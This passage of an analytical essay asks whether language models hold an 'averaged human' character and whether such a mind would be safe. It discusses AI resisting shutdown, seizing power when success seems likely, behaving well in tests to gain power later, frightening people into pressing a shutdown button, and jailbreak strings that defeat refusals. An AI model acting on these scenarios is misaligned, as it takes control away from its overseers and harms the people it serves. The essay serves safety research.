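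The base model's 50% doesn't show that it lacks preferences. A sensible person who badly wanted heads would also say 50%, because wanting an outcome doesn't make it more likely. Pretraining also penalises a predictor if its preferences distort its probabilities.

Another gap in the test is that it used tasks the finished assistant liked or disliked, so a base model with quite different tastes could also have averaged 50%. This is less of a problem for averaged human psychology, since the average person presumably doesn't want to help poison a city's water supply either. If that person's motives influenced everything the base model wrote, the preferred task should have come up more often. The result is mild evidence against this strong version of the hypothesis, but not against a version in which the motives don't affect predictions.

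Asking base models directly reveals little about their values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers concluded that these answers couldn't count as value preferences and excluded them.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the activations instead, again in post-trained models. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task by how strongly the model preferred it, and found a direction in the activations that predicted the scores. Shifting the activations for one task along this direction and those for the other against it raised the chance of the model choosing the first from about 1% to about 99%.

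The researchers also had the model play other characters. An evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the direction found with the Assistant still predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. So the characters seem to share part of the mechanism that produces their preferences, even though those preferences differ.

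If one agent were behind all the characters, whether a shoggoth or an averaged human, its own preferences might tilt all of them the same way. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which counts somewhat against both possibilities. Their evidence is limited, because the same steering had no comparable effect on a larger Qwen model, and a version of that model fine-tuned to be a sadist shared almost nothing with the default Assistant.

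In an earlier account of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the researcher used a base model's activations to predict the finished assistant's preferences on topics left out of the fitting. The correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 using the assistant's own activations. After a commenter asked for a tougher comparison, the researcher tried a program that only encodes the content of a text, and it did almost as well as the base model. The base model's result therefore may not mean that it already had many of the assistant's preferences. It may have represented only that something was a maths problem, and the assistant happens to like maths problems.

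### Emotions and brains

Emotions allow a closer comparison with people, because psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and averaged the model's activations for each emotion. The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, they changed when only the dose changed in a message about taking a painkiller.

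The vectors also affected the model's choices between activities. The researchers summarised these choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over an activity that previously had the same score. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by an average of 303 points.

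The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the main direction in which they differ correlates at 0.81 with ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the next correlates at 0.66 with how agitated or calm they are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar pleasantness direction in two open models. Either kind of predictor could have learned this arrangement, because people often describe emotions in these terms.

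The two views differ more over how the emotions work. If a model worked like a person, we would expect something like a lasting mood that changes how it thinks. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text, which may be a user's or a character's. The model can still look back at earlier tokens, so a character can stay angry for pages. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that Claude's patterns are more uniform than those neuroscientists find in human brains, and that they alter the output without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. The emotions therefore function partly as they do in people, but the mechanism looks rather different.

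Neuroscientists have also compared language models with recordings of people's brains and found similarities, mainly in how the two process language. This is some evidence that models are not entirely alien, but people's motives depend on much more than the language areas of the brain.

A person's brain carries much more from one word to the next than the word itself, whereas a language model's predictions depend only on the text so far. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* inferred from this that an alien personality would have to hide its changing state in the text, which would leave it little room. This is a good argument against an elaborate secret train of thought, but it doesn't rule out fixed alien motives, which could be in the model's parameters without passing through the text.

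### Looking where the light is

Most of this evidence comes from tools that may find human-like features more easily than alien ones. Marks and colleagues compare this problem to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to see. They worry that features a model learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learned later. If so, the features researchers understand would make models look more like a collection of human characters than they are.

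The problem is worse for persona and emotion vectors, because researchers choose a human word such as "evil" or "desperate" and then look for the matching direction. They can't search for alien motives this way because nobody has a list of words for them. Suppose a model had 100 human-like features and 100 alien ones, and a method found 80 of the human-like features and 10 of the alien ones. About 89% of the features it found would be human-like, compared with 50% of the features in the model.

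Lu and colleagues report that the directions separating their roles accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. They think the rest mostly reflects the content and grammar of the replies. That is probably right, but their method can't rule out that it also reflects something else.

The tools sometimes find processes that aren't human-like. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all without post-training, add two numbers below 100. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, it in effect rotates one position by the other, whereas people working on paper add the columns and carry. For 47 + 38, the circle that repeats every 10 gives 5, because 7 + 8 goes past 10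 and reaches 5, and the circle that repeats every 100 gives 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing GPT-J's activations for a number with ones calculated from their formula. This had about 86% of the effect of using the real activations, so the model seems to rely on the structure the formula describes. Other researchers think models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, which wouldn't be much like column addition either.

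This is the clearest evidence here of an alien process in a base model whose output looks ordinary. Llama got 98% of the sums right, and its answers gave no hint of how it found them. This doesn't imply that the same model has alien motives. Many methods can reach the one right answer to a sum, but it is much less clear that something quite unlike kindness could stand in for kindness across everything people write about it.

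### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Mistakes are useful evidence because researchers can notice them without knowing what to look for. If a model worked like a person, its mistakes should be the kinds people make, except for those caused by limited skill. An alien process should sometimes fail in ways that make no sense for a person. But limited skill can produce the same strange mistakes.

Language models sometimes claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Children who are new to decimals make the same mistake because 11 is larger than 9, but it is odd in a system that can do advanced mathematics. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way software divides numbers into tokens, which can leave the model comparing "11" with "9". On this account, the model is imitating a competent person but has poor access to the digits.

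*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) shows that a model can make an error that ignorance alone doesn't explain. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model, always said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8 when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but always got it right in a plainer format. Sandoval corrected the mistake by copying part of the model's internal activity from the plainer format into the question-and-answer format at a single stage of processing. So the model could compare the numbers, but the format affected whether it did so correctly.

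A person who can tell which number is larger can probably do so whatever the question's layout. But there may be a more familiar explanation. The format might make the model treat the numbers as a different kind of text, such as a list of software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Sandoval tested only one model and five pairs of numbers, and the question-and-answer format caused the mistake in just two of the pairs.

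Other mistakes with numbers also look human in some models but not in others. People find it harder to compare numbers that are close together. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found no such pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose wrong answers in addition were mostly off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), GPT-4.1, a stronger model, compared numbers in different notations with over 92% accuracy and made more mistakes when the numbers were close. The tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that stronger models fail in more human ways, but at least some of the strange mistakes may come from lack of skill.

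Assistants also contradict themselves in ways that people rarely do. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. They suspect the model had learned both that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. An actor given contradictory stage directions might behave similarly. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it could account for almost any inconsistent behaviour.

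The effect of meaningless strings of characters is harder to explain in human terms. Researchers have used automated searches to find strings that make assistants comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. A decent person who had refused to help with a crime would not change their mind because the request ended in gibberish. Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit a fault in the model that distorts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might distort a character. The search looks for strings that make the reply begin with agreement, after which the most plausible continuation is to keep helping.

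The rival reading is that the assistant's refusals never depended on anything like a conscience, and the string interferes with whatever they do depend on. On both readings, the fault isn't a human one. Once the string works, the model writes like an overly obliging assistant and gives no sign of being an agent with secret goals. But the strings show that an assistant can behave like a decent person on ordinary requests and stop doing so on inputs unlike anything people write.

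## What a benign default would have to mean

An assistant that refuses to help with a crime until someone adds the right gibberish is safe enough for some jobs and not for others. The same goes for an averaged human mind, which might have to meet any of three standards:

- It is harmless in conversation if talking to it doesn't hurt people.
- It is trustworthy as an agent if it doesn't cheat when it could gain by cheating and nobody would notice.
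- It is safe with unchecked power if people would be all right even though nobody could inspect, correct or stop it.

### One character in three jobs

Suppose a model contained the averaged person, who returns extra change 74% of the time and is fairly kind, a little vain and keen to stay alive.

The character would mostly do fine in conversation. A request for a lasagne recipe gives it no opportunity to steal, so the missing 26% doesn't matter there. The most likely harm is the servility that worries Heylighen, because this character wants to be liked.

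If the same character handled refunds for a shop, it would steal the money in about 26% of the cases where it could, which no shop would accept. Even a far more honest character might be a problem, because software can run in many copies. A cashier who stole at one opportunity in a thousand would seem very honest, but a thousand copies of that cashier, each with a hundred opportunities a day, would between them steal about a hundred times a day.

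Unchecked power can change the verdict again, even if the character stays the same. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith lists four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world. They are how content it is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how averse it is to the steps involved, and how much it fears failure. In a simple version, the AI tries to take power if

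pG − (1 − p)L − I > 0

where p is its chance of success, G is how much better off it would be with the power than without, L is the cost of failing and I is its aversion to the steps. If G is 10, L is 100 and I is 5, the averaged person leaves power alone until its chance of success passes about 95%, and then takes it. If I is 12, it never tries, because its aversion outweighs even a certain gain. These two characters behave identically while they are weak, so a test at that stage can't tell them apart.

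### Why values might have to be almost exactly right

A ruler can do terrible damage without malice. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one part of what people care about can make the rest worthless, an idea called value fragility. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike boredom. With enough power, it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

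Suppose a day's value is its enjoyment multiplied by its variety, and a planner cares only about enjoyment. If the planner has to choose among ordinary days, the most enjoyable one might score 8 for enjoyment and 6 for variety, giving a value of 48. If it can instead divide 100 points between the two, it puts all 100 into enjoyment and the day has a value of zero, when an even split would have given 2,500. The planner ignores variety in both cases, but this mistake does far more damage when it has more options.

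Carlsmith sets out the general argument like this:

1. An AI that developers build with anything like current techniques will have motives that aren't exactly right.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. If the AI is superintelligent, it will be able to take over the world and optimise very hard for what it wants.
4. So if developers build a superintelligence this way, the future will be almost worthless to people.

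An averaged human satisfies the first premise, since an average of everyone's motives would include some spite and wouldn't exactly match anyone's ideals. The third premise is mainly about ability, although the AI also has to want power enough to take it. The argument against an averaged human therefore depends mostly on the second premise and on what went into the average.

If the average is a weighted sum of everyone's values, it doesn't leave any of them out. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Suppose U measures everything people care about, and someone adds a mistaken value W that can never contribute more than one point. An AI that maximises U + W will lose at most one point of U, which hardly matters if U runs into the thousands.

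Maximising a weighted sum of everyone's values can still leave some people with nothing they want. Suppose 80% of people want land for parks and 20% want it for temples, and each group is weighted by its size. If every extra acre is worth as much as the last, the sum is highest when all the land becomes parks. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the acreage used as they want, the sum is highest when 80% of the land goes to parks and 20% to temples. So whether minority values survive depends on how quickly extra amounts of what people want lose value to them, as well as on whether the sum includes those values.

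An averaged human, however, would be one blended character, not a sum. It might have a mild interest in both parks and temples and build something that neither group likes. But it would get bored, because nearly everyone does, so the second premise is less convincing for it than for a mind that lacks some basic human value.

### The narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with many human-like preferences would probably treat people badly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from their book's companion site, they argue that an AI has to care about people in precisely the right way, which is a narrow target. They therefore reject the hope that an AI that cares a tiny bit about people would spare them a tiny share of the universe.

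Preferences affect each other. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change it first. A phrase such as "free people getting what they want" also has many possible meanings. An AI pursuing that goal might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, keep people under the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

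They think that someone might eventually build an AI that wants to do what people mean, but that today's training methods are far too crude to produce one. They don't claim that developers would have to list every human value perfectly.

Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are good evidence that a few human-like drives wouldn't be enough, but they are less persuasive about an averaged human. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say such outcomes seldom occur to us because we mostly deal with other people, who share an enormous number of our values. An averaged human would share them too, and no ordinary person asked to make people happy would respond by looking after nematodes. Critics could still deny that any model has such a mind, or argue that the differences between humans are already large enough to be dangerous.

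### Would people be dangerous to one another?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether the fragility argument would make most people "paperclippers" to each other. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation. Yudkowsky treats both futures as practically worthless. If those friends still held their views after careful reflection, giving them control of the universe would be about as bad, by Yudkowsky's standards, as giving it to a paperclip maximiser.

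People who agree about nearly everything in ordinary life can want very different things at the extremes. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give to a hospital, but with control of the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Selfishness makes the problem worse, since people mainly want good things for themselves. Taken far enough, the argument even gives people a reason to distrust their own future selves, whose values may have changed a little after a book or a love affair.

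One response is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't think people really are paperclippers, and he expects that many of them, given total power, would produce something far better than paperclips. But he points out that people live together peacefully partly because laws, incentives and other people's power prevent anyone from optimising the world alone, not because they have identical values.

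A commenter adds that if powerful strangers with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad too, which seems wrong. The comparison is reassuring only while the newcomers need other people or care somewhat about them. Carlsmith makes the same point about AIs, noting that a world of many AIs that want different office supplies has a balance of power but may have no place for people.

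Carlsmith's question is awkward for anyone who argues from value fragility that an averaged human would be unsafe. If small differences in values are fatal, an averaged human with unchecked power is unsafe, but so is any real person with that power. If they aren't fatal, the argument gives little reason to fear a mind whose values are within the human range. Carlsmith treats AIs differently because they are probably much less like people than people are like each other. That is a reason to doubt that a model has an averaged human mind, but not a reason to doubt that such a mind would be safe.

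In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith also distinguished an AI fit to be dictator of the universe from one that people would trust with the job more than any human. He thought the second, lower standard might not be very hard to meet. An averaged human would presumably still fail it, because some people are better than average.

### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes two ways an AI could be safe. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so they can let it run the future even though they can't stop it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but doesn't take over. As Astral Codex Ten explains in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, nobody would ever want to stop the sovereign, whereas people can stop and redirect the corrigible AI if it goes wrong.

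Yudkowsky thinks neither teaching an AI human values nor making it corrigible is feasible with present knowledge. He argues that human values are too complicated to teach correctly on the first attempt, and that corrigibility conflicts with the general ability to pursue goals, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. He compares training for corrigibility to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception for familiar problems and then lose it when the problems change.

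An averaged human is not sovereign, because its values aren't exactly right, and not strictly corrigible, because people resist being killed or brainwashed. But Carlsmith observes in his talk that most people aren't trying to kill everyone, so there may be other ways of being safe. He is interested in something like a conscientious objector, which refuses to do terrible things but doesn't resist when people retrain it or shut it down. An averaged human might refuse to do terrible things, but it would probably find accepting retraining or shutdown much harder.

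### Refusing certain actions

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that optimising very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous, but argues that developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI mainly needs motives to refuse rogue actions, and needn't want the same long-term future as people.

He has in mind the way an honest person treats lying. She won't tell a lie now, even if telling it would keep her from telling five later. Someone trying to minimise the number of lies would tell it. An AI could similarly refuse to resist shutdown because of the kind of act that is, without calculating how to keep as many AIs as possible obedient over the next century.

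Carlsmith thinks motives like honesty and corrigibility can tolerate more error than long-term values can. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an alien concept that gives the same verdicts in training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or if its behaviour there is strange but not catastrophic. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition, where a program can recognise photographs of cats well even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong. The mistake is more likely to show if the program has to produce the most catlike image possible. Some people argue that small errors in long-term values would ruin the future, but Carlsmith has seen no comparable argument that small errors in corrigibility lead to a takeover.

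His approach tries to make I larger than G in the earlier formula. Developers can also keep G small by not giving AIs long-term ambitions they don't need, and keep p small by restricting what the AIs can do. An AI with alien motives could then be safe enough for some jobs, and so could one with the motives of an averaged human, provided its scruples outweighed its ambition.

### What could still go wrong

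Carlsmith concedes that this is difficult once an AI also has to achieve things over long periods. He discusses several ways it could fail:

- An AI that won't lie may find another route to power that doesn't involve lying. This is known as the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and it gets worse as the number of available routes grows.
- If the AI's scruples are too weak, its goals will override them. If they are too strong, it may become obsessed with avoiding any risk of breaking a rule and be of little use.
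- An AI may behave well in tests in order to get power later, which would make the tests misleading.
- Even without deception, good behaviour in safe situations may not carry over to dangerous ones. Alien motives make this harder to predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to design an AI whose goals don't conflict with being corrected. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their account of MIRI's attempts to design an AI that would let people press a button to change its goal. If the AI expects 10 points from following instructions when nobody presses the button, and 4 from shutting down cleanly when somebody does, it will try to prevent the press. Its designers could rescale the scores so that both outcomes are worth 10. But if a setback then lowers the value of carrying on to 7, the AI has a reason to frighten someone into pressing the button. MIRI held workshops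 on the problem, and none of the mathematicians who attended found a good solution.

Carlsmith suspects that this research focused too much on agents that maximise one consistent measure over time, and that corrigibility will turn out to be more like a refusal to do certain things. That may avoid the button puzzle, but not the underlying conflict. An AI told to make money for ten years still has some reason to stop anyone from switching it off in the third year. Max Harms, in an interview summarised by Wilbin, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal can conflict with it.

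Despite his own reply, Carlsmith says that relying on superintelligences with strange, poorly understood motives would be extremely scary, and that a main use of earlier AIs should be to help people find a better option.

### Wanting nothing for itself

A stricter proposal is that a safe AI should have no self-interest at all. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* (2025) argues that people are usually allied with each other, not aligned. An employer and an employee may each act as if they cared about the other's interests, until the employee resigns or the employer cuts jobs. An alliance lasts while both sides benefit, and a superintelligence might get nothing from people that it couldn't provide better for itself. The post therefore proposes that AIs should care only about people's wellbeing, with something like a grandmother's love. It suggests pretraining models on perhaps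 a trillion tokens of text in which AI characters behave this way while the human characters are as self-interested as real people.

An averaged human fails this standard because averaging doesn't remove a trait that nearly everybody has. If one person cares five times as much about their own welfare as about a stranger's, and another cares fifteen times as much, the average is ten times as much.

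One way of averaging human motives would remove self-interest. If Alice wants good things for Alice and Bob wants good things for Bob, adding their wishes together gives equal concern for both and none for the AI. But a character blended from their writing might instead pick up the motive they share, wanting good things for "me". If the model applied that motive to itself, it would have its own interests to protect, including not being switched off.

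Whether the default character's self-interest matters depends on the job. Shops routinely employ self-interested people and mostly trust them, with help from wages, audits and the law. Carlsmith's approach could also allow an AI some self-interest if the AI reliably refused to act on it in dangerous ways. But if the character had unchecked power, only its scruples and its concern for others would restrain it, because wages and audits would no longer apply.

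Selflessness alone would not make an AI corrigible. A devoted grandmother may hide the car keys because she thinks driving is too dangerous, and refuse to give them back however often her family asks. An AI that wanted only what was best for people could be wrong about what that was and resist correction in the same way, on a much larger scale.

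## Ordinary decency and whether averaging cancels vices

Most people get through the day without stealing or hurting anyone, though very few are as selfless as a devoted grandmother. The case that an averaged human would be benign starts from this ordinary decency. Its defenders can argue that a system that copies decent people will itself be decent, that people's vices cancel out in the average, and that any that remain will at least be familiar.

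### Copying people who are not ruthless

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes considers an AI that can found a company and run it for years. Such an AI can't be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks there are only two explanations in practice for how it finds ones that work. Either the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, or it has learned to predict what a skilled person would do and does that.

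An AI that searches for actions that achieve a goal tends to become ruthless, even if the goal sounds harmless. If the goal is to make someone happy, the most reliable method may be to drug them by force, and a rule against lying easily becomes a rule against getting caught lying. An AI that copies people doesn't have this tendency by default, because most people it copies don't behave that way.

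Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and imitating seems to undermine this argument, but Byrnes isn't persuaded by it. In a language model, the step from predicting a token to producing it is mechanical. For a person, predicting a friend's next word involves hearing, while saying it involves moving the tongue. A model that accurately predicts how an honest customer behaves will therefore write an honest customer, whatever is happening inside the model. This answers the objection well for situations like those in the training text, but not for ones nobody has written about.

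Other critics doubt that people are so nice. One commenter on the post asks whether those who expect minds to be kind have met anyone besides their unusually sweet friends, and says that most of history looks ruthless. The same commenter puts sociopaths at about 10% of the population, though other estimates are closer to 2%. Another replies that the claim was only that minds aren't sociopaths by default, which is much weaker than saying they are safe and nice. Both commenters seem right. Not being a sociopath is enough for most conversations and some jobs, but many people who aren't sociopaths still cheat on their expense claims.

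The first commenter also offers a more hopeful argument, about a person who controls an obedient superintelligence. This person could help others with almost no sacrifice, so they would need only slightly more inclination to help than to harm. Suppose a ruler cares about a stranger's welfare one twentieth as much as her own. She won't give up 1 unit of her own welfare to give strangers 10, because she counts their 10 as only 0.5. If technology reduces her sacrifice to 0.1, she will. The argument should also apply to an AI with an average person's motives, as long as it cares about others at all. But the same power makes harm easy, so a group that the ruler slightly dislikes would be in danger. The commenter admits that a sadist in this position could create something worse than death.

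### How much averaging removes

Averaging might cancel out the sadism of a small minority. If 2% of people want strangers to suffer as much as they want to be happy themselves, they give strangers' happiness a weight of −1 relative to their own. If everyone else gives it a weight of +0.1, the average is about +0.08, so the averaged person is mildly kind.

Vices that come in opposite pairs can cancel completely. Put decent conduct at zero, recklessness above it and cowardice below it. A person at +1 and a person at −1 then average out to someone sensibly brave. With many people, the result depends on how far their vices go together. If each person's departure from the norm has variance σ², and any two people's departures have correlation ρ, the average of n people has variance

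σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula comes from adding up the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by n². With σ = 1 it gives these values:

| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.802 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

If people's vices are independent, averaging over a million people cancels them almost perfectly. If the correlation between any two people is 0.2, the variance of the average never falls below 20% of one person's variance, so a million people do no better than five independent ones would. Correlation arises when something pushes many people the same way, such as a shared upbringing or the same newspapers. Each person's vice has a shared part and a personal part, and averaging removes only the personal part.

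Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the same formula to study how the error of an average forecast falls as more forecasters are added, using a survey of professional forecasters in the United States from 1968 to 2023. The correlations between forecasters' errors were about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for economic growth. For inflation one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasts reduced the expected squared error by about 34% compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 39%. For growth, the reductions were only 16% and 18%. Most of the benefit came from the first five to ten forecasters.

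The objection to cancellation still applies when correlations differ from one pair of people to another. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula holds, on average over all groups of a given size, if it uses the average variance and the average covariance. A better defense of cancellation is that vices may be less correlated than economists' forecasts, since economists all read the same statistics. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for vices, but people who write on the internet read one another, so a correlation near zero would be surprising.

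### Vices that everyone shares

The variance measures how far the average strays from what is typical of people, and what is typical may not be decent. If people are on average μ away from decent conduct, the expected squared distance of their average from decency is

μ² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The first term doesn't contain n. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the total falls from 2 for one person to 1.2 for a million, and the part due to the shared bias stays at 1.

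Favouring one's own group is probably such a bias. If everyone gives their own group 10% more than they give outsiders, so does the averaged person. People's biases towards different groups cancel only if the average adds up favours to particular, named groups and those groups are the same size. If 70% of the writers belong to one group and 30% to the other, the majority keeps a net advantage of 4 percentage points. A character that learns the general habit of favouring its own group keeps the full 10% bias.

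Another commenter on Byrnes's post gives an example of a prejudice that averaging would not have removed, however many people were polled. The commenter remembers the 1980s and thinks the public might well have voted then to "cure" gay people by rewriting their minds.

A similar result holds for judgements about right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% with 101. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. On a moral question that most people get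 wrong, the majority of a large crowd is less likely to be right than a random person. And if the jurors all follow a few opinion leaders, the jury is only about as reliable as those few.

Some vices have no opposite to cancel them. A miser and a spendthrift can average out to someone sensible with money, but a cruel person and a person with no cruelty average out to someone somewhat cruel. If a tenth of people have a cruelty of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1. That may still be a great improvement, because someone might need a cruelty of at least 0.5 to torture a prisoner, and the averaged person would never do it. But if small amounts of cruelty lead to small unkindnesses, averaging just spreads the same total unkindness more thinly. Averaging also dilutes unusual virtue, so the averaged person won't hide refugees in the attic.

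### A mixture cancels nothing

This arithmetic applies to a single blended character. If a predictor keeps its types of writer distinct, as the evidence mostly suggests, each conversation gets one of them with all its vices. When opposite vices at +1 and −1 average to zero, every character drawn from the mixture is still one point away from zero. The expected squared distance from decency for one drawn character is μ² + σ², however many people wrote the training text. The 2% who want strangers to suffer also remain among the characters that can be drawn.

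Developers could bring back some of the averaging by generating many replies and taking a vote. This would help against rare bad characters if the replies came from different characters. But replies to the same prompt share a context and a model, so their faults are likely to be strongly correlated, and voting would then do little to remove them.

### Whether averaged motives form one agent

Suppose training did blend everyone's motives. The result might still not want anything consistently. Imagine that a friend has written a bad novel, and that one can tell the truth about it, say nothing, or flatter. Three people rank these options differently:

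- Ann prefers truth to silence and silence to flattery.
- Ben prefers silence to flattery and flattery to truth.
- Cat prefers flattery to truth and truth to silence, because she thinks silence is the cruellest response.

Two of the three people prefer truth to silence, two prefer silence to flattery, and two prefer flattery to truth. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. A mind that followed the majority would be easy to exploit. If it would pay a penny for each change it preferred, someone could move it from silence to truth, then to flattery, then back to silence, and collect three pence each time round. Whoever set the order of the choices could also decide the outcome, because if the mind compared two options and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win.

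Cycles needn't be common. If all rankings are equally likely, three people choosing among three options produce a cycle only about 6% of the time. The chance rises with more people and more options, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it can be much lower when people's preferences have some structure. If everyone agrees on how to line up the options, such as tax rates from low to high, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite, majorities never cycle and the median person's favourite beats every other option. The novel example has no such order. If silence is placed between truth and flattery, for example, Cat ranks the middle option last.

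Other ways of combining rankings have their own problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It always gives a consistent overall ranking.
- It puts one option above another if everybody does.
- It ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two.
- It doesn't make one person a dictator.

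Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the average can use that information, the prospects are better. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, set out a theorem with three conditions. Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under uncertainty. The group's preferences do too. And if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. As Mongin (1994) states the conclusion, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

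U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

So averaged motives can form a single consistent agent, at least in principle. The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann is indifferent between certain silence and a gamble with a 70% chance of truth and a 30% chance of flattery. If truth has a utility of 1 for her and flattery 0, silence must have 0.7. With similar figures for the other two, adding up the utilities gives the group a clear favourite:

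| | Truth | Silence | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.6 |
| Total with Ann's figures doubled | **2.5** | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Total with Cat's figures doubled | 2.0 | 1.7 | **2.6** |

Silence wins at first, but doubling Ann's figures makes truth win, and doubling Cat's makes flattery win. Neither change affects the choices Ann and Cat would make or the gambles they would accept. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, expected utility theory gives each person a separate scale, which we can stretch or shift without changing the preferences it describes. A sum across people is therefore meaningless until something fixes how the scales compare. Mononen also says in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we can't separate the theorem's weights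 from the utilities within expected utility theory, though we often can outside it.

Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as the table does for its first total, gives a person choosing between ice creams as much weight as a person who will die if the choice goes wrong. The alternative is to judge how much people care from how they write, which gives more weight to people who exaggerate. A fanatic whose utilities run from 0 to 1,000 can outweigh 999 people whose utilities run from 0 to 1. Pretraining text includes writing by many fanatics, and "the average of human motives" doesn't describe a definite set of motives until someone decides how much to reduce the fanatics' weight.

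People disagree about facts as well as goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances. Suppose each puts his chance of winning at 80%, and values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0. Each then expects to gain 0.4. A mind that averaged their beliefs would give each man a 50% chance, expect a loss of 0.5 for both and call off the duel. It would be right to do so, even though both men wanted to fight. Averaging works well when errors of fact point in opposite directions, as they do here.

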